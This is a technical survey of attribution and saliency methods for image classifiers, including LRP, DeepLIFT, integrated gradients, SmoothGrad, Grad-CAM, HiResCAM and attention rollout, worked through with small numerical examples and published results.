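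Gibaru and Nyiri proved that the flow LRP computes is the only one with zero cost, the lowest possible. Using the weighted activations as the reference gives the basic rule, and using only their positive parts gives the α = 1, β = 0 rule. The proof gives no reason to prefer one reference over another, as Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge, so the user still has to choose one. But the formulation makes conservation an explicit condition at every node, which exposes a flaw in the αβ rule.

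The flaw appears at nodes whose terms all have the same sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, a node should pass twice its relevance to its positive terms and take back the excess through its negative terms, but a node with only positive terms cannot do the second step. Common implementations skip that step, which doubles the relevance. In the two-pixel network this happens at the output and again at h1, so the heat map becomes (12, 4), which sums to 16 instead of 5. The corrected rule divides the relevance normally at such nodes and gives (5, 0).

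The derivation also led to a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which fits the whole flow to the reference amounts at once instead of fitting the proportions at each node. Awkwardly, the method divides the relevance differently if one multiplies a hidden node's output by 9 and divides its outgoing weights by 9, even though this doesn't change what the network computes. It also took 22 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 seconds for α = 1, β = 0.

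Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison of the rules on VGG-16 helps explain why the disagreement over LRP has lasted. For each of 50 photographs, they ranked the pixels by absolute relevance for the most probable class and for the runner-up. The correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 with the α = 1, β = 0 rule and 0.76 with the basic rule, which agrees with the findings of Sixt and colleagues. But when they blurred patches in order of relevance and tracked the score, the α = 1, β = 0 maps did far better, at 0.43, compared with 0.05 for the basic rule and about zero for random maps.

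The basic rule assigned 92% of the score to the network's bias terms, and its positive and negative values largely cancelled within each patch. A tiny amount of noise changed its maps by 1.5%, compared with only 0.06% for the α = 1, β = 0 maps. The blurring test can give a high score to a map that covers the object even if the map doesn't distinguish between two similar classes. So there is reason to prefer positive-only rules for showing where the network found its evidence, but they are a poor choice for explaining why it chose one class over another.

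### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which also works backwards through the layers but breaks down the difference between the score and its value on a reference input, another name for the baseline. The method runs the network on both inputs, records the difference at every node, and divides the difference in the score among the pixels that differ.

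A saturated network shows the benefit of using a reference input. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which rises with the inputs until it reaches 1. At (1, 1) the ReLU is inactive, so the gradient is zero, and the basic rule assigns the whole score to the constant 1. DeepLIFT with (0, 0) as the reference, where the score is 0, divides the difference of 1 equally and gives each input 0.5.

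DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in relevance. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the basic rule assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. At x = 9.9, it assigns zero to both. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to x in the first case and zero in the second.

At a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference. At a ReLU, Rescale, the simpler version of DeepLIFT, multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In the two-pixel network with the reference (0, 0), this factor is 1 at both hidden nodes, and the heat map is again (5, 0). With the reference (0, 2), which scores 2, the difference in score is 3 and the map becomes (3, 0).

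Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking what one wants to measure differences against. They compared handwritten digits with an all-black image and, for DNA, sometimes averaged the results over shuffled versions of the sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that a related method, DeepSHAP, includes such averaging.

Rescale can assign zero relevance to an input that affects the output. For example, the smaller of two numbers can be written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, the output is 3, and Rescale assigns 0 to x1 and 3 to x2. The alternative rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative contributions at a ReLU separately and averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added. It assigns 1.5 to each input here.

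In the two-pixel network, RevealCancel changes the result at h2. The positive term of 2 raises the node's output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. The negative term of −1 has no effect if it comes first, because the output is already zero, and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. h2 has a weight of 2 in the score, so these averages become 3 and −1. Adding the contributions of 1 and 2 through h1 gives the map (4, 1), a fourth answer that sums to 5.

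Of the methods with a modified backward pass that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT kept its dependence on the later layers. They traced this to its rule for weighted sums, in which a negative weight flips the sign of the relevance. When they removed this sign flip, DeepLIFT's maps converged like those of the other methods.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods change how the gradient is calculated instead of dividing up the score. To compute a gradient, a program passes a signal backwards from the class score, multiplying it by the weights. In the ordinary gradient, the signal passes through a ReLU only if that ReLU was on when the network classified the image. In deconvolution, introduced by Zeiler and Fergus, the signal passes only if it is positive, whether or not the ReLU was on. In guided backpropagation, by Springenberg and colleagues, the signal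 passes only if it is positive and the ReLU was on.

In the two-pixel network, both ReLUs are on and both signals are positive, so the ordinary gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all give (5, 0). The results differ for a rival class with the score h1 − 2·h2. The signal at h2 is now −2, and the ordinary gradient is (1 − 4, 1 + 1) = (−3, 2). Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block the −2 and give (1, 1), which omits the negative effect of x1 on the rival class.

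Guided backpropagation became popular because it produces sharp outlines on photographs, where the ordinary gradient looks like noise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that much of this sharpness comes from the image itself. They first studied a network with one convolutional layer and one dense layer, both with random weights, so it had learned nothing about the classes. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

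A random filter activates its ReLU only if it points at least roughly in the same direction as the image patch beneath it. Guided backpropagation adds up many such filters with only positive weights, so their random differences cancel and the patch they have in common remains. The ordinary gradient adds them with weights of both signs, so the patch cancels too, leaving only noise. Deconvolution also produces noise in this network, because it includes filters that did not respond. Adding max pooling removes most of those filters, and deconvolution then recovers much of the image as well.

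Small filters are important because a small patch needs fewer of them for the averaging to work. In the experiments, 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer picture than 70,000 hidden nodes that each took the whole image as input.

Training changes the result somewhat because learned filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges. The recovered image is therefore only partial and can look like a deliberate selection of the important parts. However, Nie and colleagues found that the selection happens mainly in the convolutional layers and hardly depends on the class. Randomizing the dense layers at the top of VGG-16 barely changed the guided backpropagation map. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less with guided backpropagation and deconvolution than with the ordinary gradient.

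They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps barely changed and still showed a clear panda. Sarpong and Commey use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks because of its modified backward pass.

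## Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation alter the gradient, but the unaltered gradient can also be used to make a heat map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this for a large convolutional network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. They extended this idea to deep networks with a first-order Taylor expansion at the given image, which replaces each pixel's weight with the slope of the score with respect to that pixel.

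One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each slope and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel. The map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

They expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, so they used the gradient map in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program has to draw a box around the object. Pixels in the top 5% of the map supplied typical colours for the object, and pixels in the bottom 30% supplied colours for the background. A segmentation program then used these colours to separate the object from the background. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but its training included the positions of objects,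 whereas this network had learned from class labels alone. Gradient maps can therefore help to find the object, but the contest is weak evidence about individual pixels because the segmentation step merged them into regions.

### Why gradient maps are grainy

Gradient maps of photographs usually look like scattered dots. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. Either the network depends on scattered pixels, or the slopes fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that their values at one image mean little. To illustrate this fluctuation, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with a tiny amount of noise added, and recorded the slopes for one pixel. The slopes changed considerably, although the two pictures looked the same and the network classified every image in between correctly.

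The two-pixel network behaves this way where a ReLU switches off. At (1, 3.9), its score is 5.0 and its slopes are (5, 0). At (1, 4.1), the score is 5.1, but h2 is off, so the slopes are (1, 1).

Depth makes this worse. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved that in ReLU networks with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, falling to about 0.001 after ten layers. In ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth when the network also rescales its activations in the usual way. These results apply before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

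Max pooling adds to the grain. Its backward pass sends the whole signal to one position in each window and nothing to the others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports a jump in fine-scale variation at each max-pooling step and a clear difference after replacing max pooling with average pooling. Some vision transformers have a similar problem. In Swin Transformers, which compute attention inside small windows, gradient maps can show artefacts along the window borders, according to Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*

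The slopes in a grainy gradient map are correct, but they describe a neighbourhood of the input so small that they may reveal little about why the network chose the class. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend at zero. On four image datasets, with ten training runs for each, the networks with rounder bends had smoother gradient maps on average. At least part of the grain therefore reflects the function that the network computes.

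### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum over k = 1 … n of gradient(x + noise_k).

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each pixel. They found that a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range usually worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. VarGrad uses the same copies but takes the variance of each slope instead of its average:

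VarGrad(x) = (average of gradient(x + noise_k)²) − (average of gradient(x + noise_k))².

At (1, 4) in the two-pixel network, h2 is exactly at its switching point. With a little noise, about half the copies have slopes of (5, 0) and the other half have slopes of (1, 1). SmoothGrad gives their average, (3, 0.5), and VarGrad gives their variance, (4, 0.25). At (1, 2), h2 is well above zero and nearly every copy has slopes of (5, 0). SmoothGrad stays at (5, 0), but VarGrad falls to (0, 0), even though the score still depends strongly on x1.

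VarGrad thus shows where the slopes are unstable, which is not necessarily where they are large. In this example, the variance isolates features that are not robust, although Nishankar and colleagues describe it as isolating robust ones. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by expanding both formulas into series. VarGrad's series does not contain the gradient, only higher derivatives, which describe how the slopes change.

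Seo and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because its series expansion consists of the original gradient plus higher derivatives. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise is smoothing by definition, and expanding that average produces a series of this kind. Their proof also requires a function that can be differentiated several times, but the gradient of a ReLU network has jumps.

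A better reason for caution is that SmoothGrad explains a slightly different function. Averaging the slopes over the noisy copies gives the slope of the average score, so the map describes a blurred version of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a version a surrogate, and treat the difference in fine detail between its explanation and the original network's as a loss of faithfulness. Training with a rounder ReLU avoids the surrogate, but it doesn't help explain an existing network.

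The noise level also affects the map. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour show in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) that taking the gradient amplifies rapid variations in the score, while adding noise suppresses them. Together, the two steps keep a middle band of frequencies, which depends on the noise level. They prove that two noise levels can give contradictory maps of the same decision in a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared slopes. A user who adjusts the noise until the map looks right may therefore just be choosing the map they expected. The researchers propose a fixed rule for setting the noise level. They also prefer to square the slopes so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel, although this removes the sign.

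The added noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients at images with invalid pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as one reason why SmoothGrad's maps still contain noise.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and acknowledged that they had no known right answer to compare them with. In 200 random images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, particularly for objects on a uniform background.

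### Gradient times input and basic LRP

Gradient times input treats a deep network's slopes as the weights of a linear model. The two-pixel network's slopes at (1, 2) are (1 + 2·2, 1 − 2·0.5) = (5, 0). Multiplying each slope by its input gives (1·5, 2·0) = (5, 0).

This is the map that the basic rule of LRP gave, and Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed why. Suppose input i feeds node j, which feeds node k. Under the basic rule, the relevance that travels along this route is

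(a_i·w_ij / a_j) × (a_j·w_jk / a_k) × R_k.

The activation a_j cancels. If the relevance starts as node k's own activation, a_k cancels as well, which leaves a_i·w_ij·w_jk. Adding these products over all routes from an input to the output gives the input's value times the output's gradient with respect to that input. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so it leaves the calculation unchanged, while an inactive one blocks both the gradient and the relevance. At a max-pooling node, both pass only to the largest input.

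The proof requires the denominator to include each node's bias. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the result to the ε rule in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The extended result is exact as ε approaches zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

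### Saturation and the path from a baseline

Gradient times input also fails on saturated networks like the one that DeepLIFT handled with a reference input. A one-input version is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

at x = 2. The input has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input.

The scores of real classifiers level off in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the scores of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a black image brightens into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the photograph does not capture most of the rise.

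Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the image. The straight path from the baseline x′ to the image x is

x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1.

As α increases, each pixel changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) × slope_i(x′ + α(x − x′)).

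Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the score, f(x) − f(x′). The total is a sum with one term for each pixel, and that term is the pixel's integrated gradient:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ slope_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's difference from the baseline by its average slope along the path. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

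A computer approximates the integral by dividing the path into m equal steps, averaging the slopes at the ends of the steps and multiplying by x_i − x′_i. In the saturated example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the values add up to f(x) − f(x′), and using more steps if they don't. This check can miss errors that cancel between pixels.

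For the two-pixel network with baseline (0, 0), the path is (α, 2α). Along it, h1 = 3α and h2 = α, so both ReLUs stay on and the slopes remain (5, 0). Integrated gradients therefore also gives (5, 0).

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this for all ReLU networks without biases. Halving the brightness of the image halves the score of such a network, so the slopes are the same all along the path from black, and one gradient gives the exact integral. They suggest removing the biases from ordinary networks to save computation, and report only a small loss of accuracy. Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients from black are the same calculation in these networks, so their agreement on (5, 0) is not independent confirmation.

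### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty explanation from a faulty network or from unnatural test images. Their main requirements are:

- Completeness: the values add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in only one input and have different scores, that input receives a value other than zero. An input that never affects the function receives zero.
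- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input have the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of them. Completeness follows from the derivation, and the first part of sensitivity follows from completeness. The plain gradient fails that part in the saturated example.

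DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. The paper makes the same criticism of LRP, but this does not apply to the basic rule with biases in the denominators, which equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

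Invariance is desirable when the goal is to find out which inputs affect the output, because the answer should then be the same for f and g. Someone studying the internal calculation may instead want to see the difference.

Integrated gradients isn't the only method that satisfies the axioms, since paths other than the straight line satisfy them too. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averaging over several paths can meet the same requirements. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller number, as Rescale did. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can change, which is the idea behind Shapley values, splits the credit equally, as RevealCancel did. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that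 "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later gave four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but a user still needs a reason to accept one of those sets.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for photographs. They wanted a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score alone is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change can give a picture of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant", and a map computed with the altered picture as the baseline would show traces of that change.

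With a black baseline, however, black pixels get no credit, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. Any other single-colour baseline likewise gives no credit to pixels of its own colour.

The baseline can even reverse a map's sign. Suppose brightness in the two-pixel network runs from 0 to 2. The image (1, 2) still scores 5, and integrated gradients gives:

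| Baseline | Baseline score | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Grey (1, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White (2, 2) | 10 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Each row is correct, because pixel x1 raises the score compared with black and lowers it compared with white. This matters for a map that Sundararajan and colleagues made to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The map was positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside, and they concluded that the network focuses on the edges. These signs are relative to a black image, so it would be worth repeating the analysis with another baseline before drawing that conclusion.

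*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives. One makes each pixel as different as possible from the original, which removes the blind spot, but the resulting baseline contains a lot of information about the image and so represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it favours fine detail, because a pixel similar to its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. Random noise doesn't favour any colour, but some of its pixels will happen to match the image, and those pixels will be blank in the attribution map.

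Averaging the maps from many random baselines solves that last problem. Expected gradients, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws the baselines from the training data. For each sample it picks a random training image x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, computes

(x_i − x′_i) × slope_i(x′ + α(x − x′)),

and then averages the results. The values add up to the image's score minus the average score of the training images, once there are enough samples. The map therefore compares the image with typical data instead of with an absence. In the table, averaging the three baselines gives (0, 0), because the image scores no higher than they do on average.

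*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* recommends using a healthy version of the same scan as the baseline. It proves that if this baseline has a neutral prediction and differs from the scan only in the features that cause the prediction, all the credit falls on those features. The proof is simple, since a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero credit. Producing such an image is difficult because it requires knowing the relevant features or having a generator that changes only them.

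### Choosing the path

The path from the baseline to the image also affects the result. In the two-pixel network, going from (0, 0) to (1, 2) by changing x1 first and then x2 gives the attributions (5, 0), the same as the straight line. Changing x2 first raises the score from 0 to 2, and then changing x1 raises it to 5, so the attributions are (3, 2). Both maps satisfy completeness.

The straight path from black consists of dimmed copies of the photograph, and the slopes at some of them may be erratic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first, and in an example with a flower pot, its map has less noise outside the pot. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) looks for a path that avoids regions with steep slopes. *FRInGe* (2026) points out that another approach, which keeps the path close to realistic images, depends on a second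 network to generate them. A fault in that network can then affect the explanation of the classifier.

Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce noise with little extra computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) splits the image into components using singular value decomposition, a standard way of ranking the patterns in a grid of numbers by strength. Its path adds broad structure first and fine detail later, and the paper reports cleaner maps than other path methods. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows how sampling baselines relates to giving some parts of the path more weight.

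Attributions are generally not linear when the path adapts to the network. Two networks and their sum may each have a different path, so adding the two networks' attributions need not give the attributions for their sum. Less noise also doesn't prove that an explanation is better, since guided backpropagation produces clear pictures that hardly depend on the class.

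## Heat maps read from inner layers: class activation maps and attention

Gradient maps become grainier as the gradient passes back through the many layers between the class score and the pixels. Another family of methods stops at an inner layer, computes one value for each position there, and enlarges this small map to the size of the image. For convolutional networks, this is usually the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expect that layer to be the best compromise because its features respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but still have positions, which the dense layers lose.

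### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages:

score = sum over maps k of w_k × (1/Z) × sum over positions of A_k(i, j),

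where A_k(i, j) is the value of map k at position (i, j), w_k is the map's weight for the class, and Z is the number of positions. Swapping the two sums gives

score = sum over positions of [(1/Z) × sum over maps k of w_k × A_k(i, j)].

The expression in brackets is the contribution of one position. The contributions add up to the score, so CAM satisfies conservation for positions in the last layer, but not for pixels. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

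Many networks of the time ended in several dense layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace these with average pooling and retrain. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, but the resulting maps located objects well. On the ImageNet localisation task, CAM failed on 42.9% of the test images, or 37.1% with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

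### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings and needs no retraining. It has four steps:

1. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map.
2. Average the slopes over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, position by position.
4. Set negative results to zero with ReLU and enlarge the map by interpolation.

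Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because positions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located objects less accurately.

The two-pixel network has no feature maps, so this example uses a network with two 2 × 2 feature maps, whose averages are 2 and 1. The network ends by multiplying these averages by weights of 4 and −4 and adding the results, so the score is 4·2 − 4·1 = 4. Each average covers four positions, so the slope of the score is 4/4 = 1 at every position in the first map and −4/4 = −1 at every position in the second. Because the slope is constant within each map, the averaged slopes are also 1 and −1.

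| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| After ReLU | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The weighted sum is the CAM, and its values add up to the score of 4. The ReLU removes the top-right evidence against the class, so the values in the final map add up to 6.

A variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the class, so the detail in the combined map is weak evidence about the decision.

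### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to produce heat maps that cover several objects of the same class. In their hypothetical example, three feature maps detect parts of the object at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, with a slope of 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives these feature maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest detections nearly disappear from the heat map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive slopes and weights each one separately, using a formula based on higher derivatives. In the example, the ideal weights would make all three feature maps count equally.

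This problem does not arise in networks with global average pooling, where the slope is the same at every position regardless of the detected area's size. The method also discards more negative evidence than Grad-CAM. In the 2 × 2 example, the second feature map gets a weight of zero because all its slopes are negative, so the top left and bottom right become equally strong.

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found several weak points in the derivation of Grad-CAM++, including a formula that can become numerically unstable. It concludes that Grad-CAM produces nearly the same maps as Grad-CAM++ when negative gradients are set to zero before averaging.

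### Highlighting places the score did not use

Suppose a second network has the same two feature maps but no pooling. Its final dense layer has a separate weight for each position: 4 for the top left of map 1, −4 for the top right of map 2, and 0 for all the others. The score is 4·4 − 4·2 = 8, and nothing in the bottom row affects it. But the averaged slopes are still 1 and −1, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as before, including the 2 at the bottom right.

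Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value in a feature map by its own slope. This is gradient times input applied to the last convolutional layer. In the second network it gives 16 at the top left, −8 at the top right and 0 in the bottom row, for a total of 8.

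For any network with a single dense layer after its convolutional layers, HiResCAM provably shows exactly the terms that make up the score, apart from the bias. If the network applies global average pooling before the dense layer, as ResNets do, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM agree up to a constant factor, so the choice between them doesn't matter for many common networks. With several dense layers, none of the three methods has this guarantee.

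People may still prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's more accurate ones. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who for most classes judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For lung abnormalities on chest scans, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the flaw on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They trained a VGG-16 with some weights in its first dense layer fixed at zero, which cut off the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on the score. The network's top five predictions still included the right class for 87.0% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4%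 without this restriction.

The test images had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. The researchers measured highlighting in the strip from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Grad-CAM scored about 0.22 on both sets of 100 images, and the five other methods that use one weight per map scored between 0.19 and 0.33. HiResCAM scored 0.

This result is strong because the network's design determines the right answer for the blocked strip. But HiResCAM's maps were blank over 61% of the image, far more than the 24% that the network could not use. Nine of each map's fourteen rows were blank, and those rows cover most of the image when the map is enlarged. Many of the pixels under them still affected the score, because the convolutional filters carried their information up into the other five rows.

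### Stretching a small grid over the image

All these methods assume that a position in the feature map corresponds to the pixels directly beneath it. In ResNet-50's final 7-by-7 grid, each position lies over a 32-by-32-pixel block, but a single 3-by-3 filter there combines information from an area at least 96 pixels wide.

The grid is also too coarse for small objects. When Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers, leaving a 14 by 14 grid, the localisation error over five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0% on the validation images, though classification became slightly worse. Interpolation makes an enlarged map look smooth, but it doesn't show where within a block the evidence lies.

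In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) investigated which pixels a position in the 7 × 7 grid depends on. They repeatedly changed the original image in small steps that reduced the activation at that position. The pixels that changed most had the greatest influence on it. In a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet-101 depended on a small area such as an ear, but others depended on much of the body and the background. In the deeper of their face recognition networks, positions at the top of the grid drew mainly on the centre of the face. A bright cell at the top of a CAM map may therefore reflect evidence from lower down in the image.

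FAME explains a classification by using the same procedure to reduce the class score. At each step, it computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, divides it by its largest absolute value and changes the image by at most 1/255 of the pixel range. After 500 steps, it takes the absolute difference between the changed and original images, converts it to grey and blurs it to produce the heat map.

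FAME thus avoids the enlargement, but unlike CAM, it maps where changes reduce the score most effectively, which is a form of sensitivity measured along a series of altered images. Because the map uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether the class score rose or fell with a pixel's brightness. In a comparison on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removing the top 10% of pixels harmed the classifier more with FAME's ranking than with Grad-CAM's, but at 50%, Grad-CAM's ranking did slightly more harm. The figures for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM were practically identical, as expected for networks with average pooling. FAME is slow, and Zhang and Günther have not yet tried it on transformers.

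### Patches, tokens and self-attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds a code for the patch's position to each token, because the calculation would otherwise ignore the order of the tokens. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch but gathers information as it passes through the layers. The network computes the class scores from this token's final value.

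Tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each token produces three lists of numbers by weighted sums: a query, a key and a value. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, set out the standard calculation. To update token i, the network compares its query q_i with the key k_j of every token:

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is their length. The softmax function turns these results into attention weights a_ij, which are positive and add up to 1 for each i. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

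o_i = sum over tokens j of a_ij × v_j.

Several such calculations, called heads, run in parallel. A residual connection adds their combined output to the token's old content, and a small dense network then processes each token separately.

### Attention rollout

The attention weights of the class token look like a ready-made heat map, since there is one for every patch. After the first layer, however, the token at a patch's position also contains information from other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed for text, tries to trace this mixing back to the input. It averages the attention weights over the heads and adds the identity matrix I, which stands for the old content that each token keeps:

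Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I.

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout:

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1.

The class token's row of R is the heat map. The entry for each patch is a sum over all routes from that patch to the class token, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

In a small example with two layers and two patches, the class token in layer 1 divides its attention equally between the patches, while both patches attend only to patch 1. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 2. The last layer's attention alone would therefore give patch 2 all the credit. After adding the identity matrix, the class token in layer 2 is half its own layer 1 output and half patch 2's layer 1 output. The class token's layer 1 output is half initial class token, a quarter patch 1 and a quarter patch 2. Patch 2's is half patch 1 and half patch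 2. The rollout therefore gives each patch 0.5·0.25 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.375 and leaves 0.25 for the initial class token.

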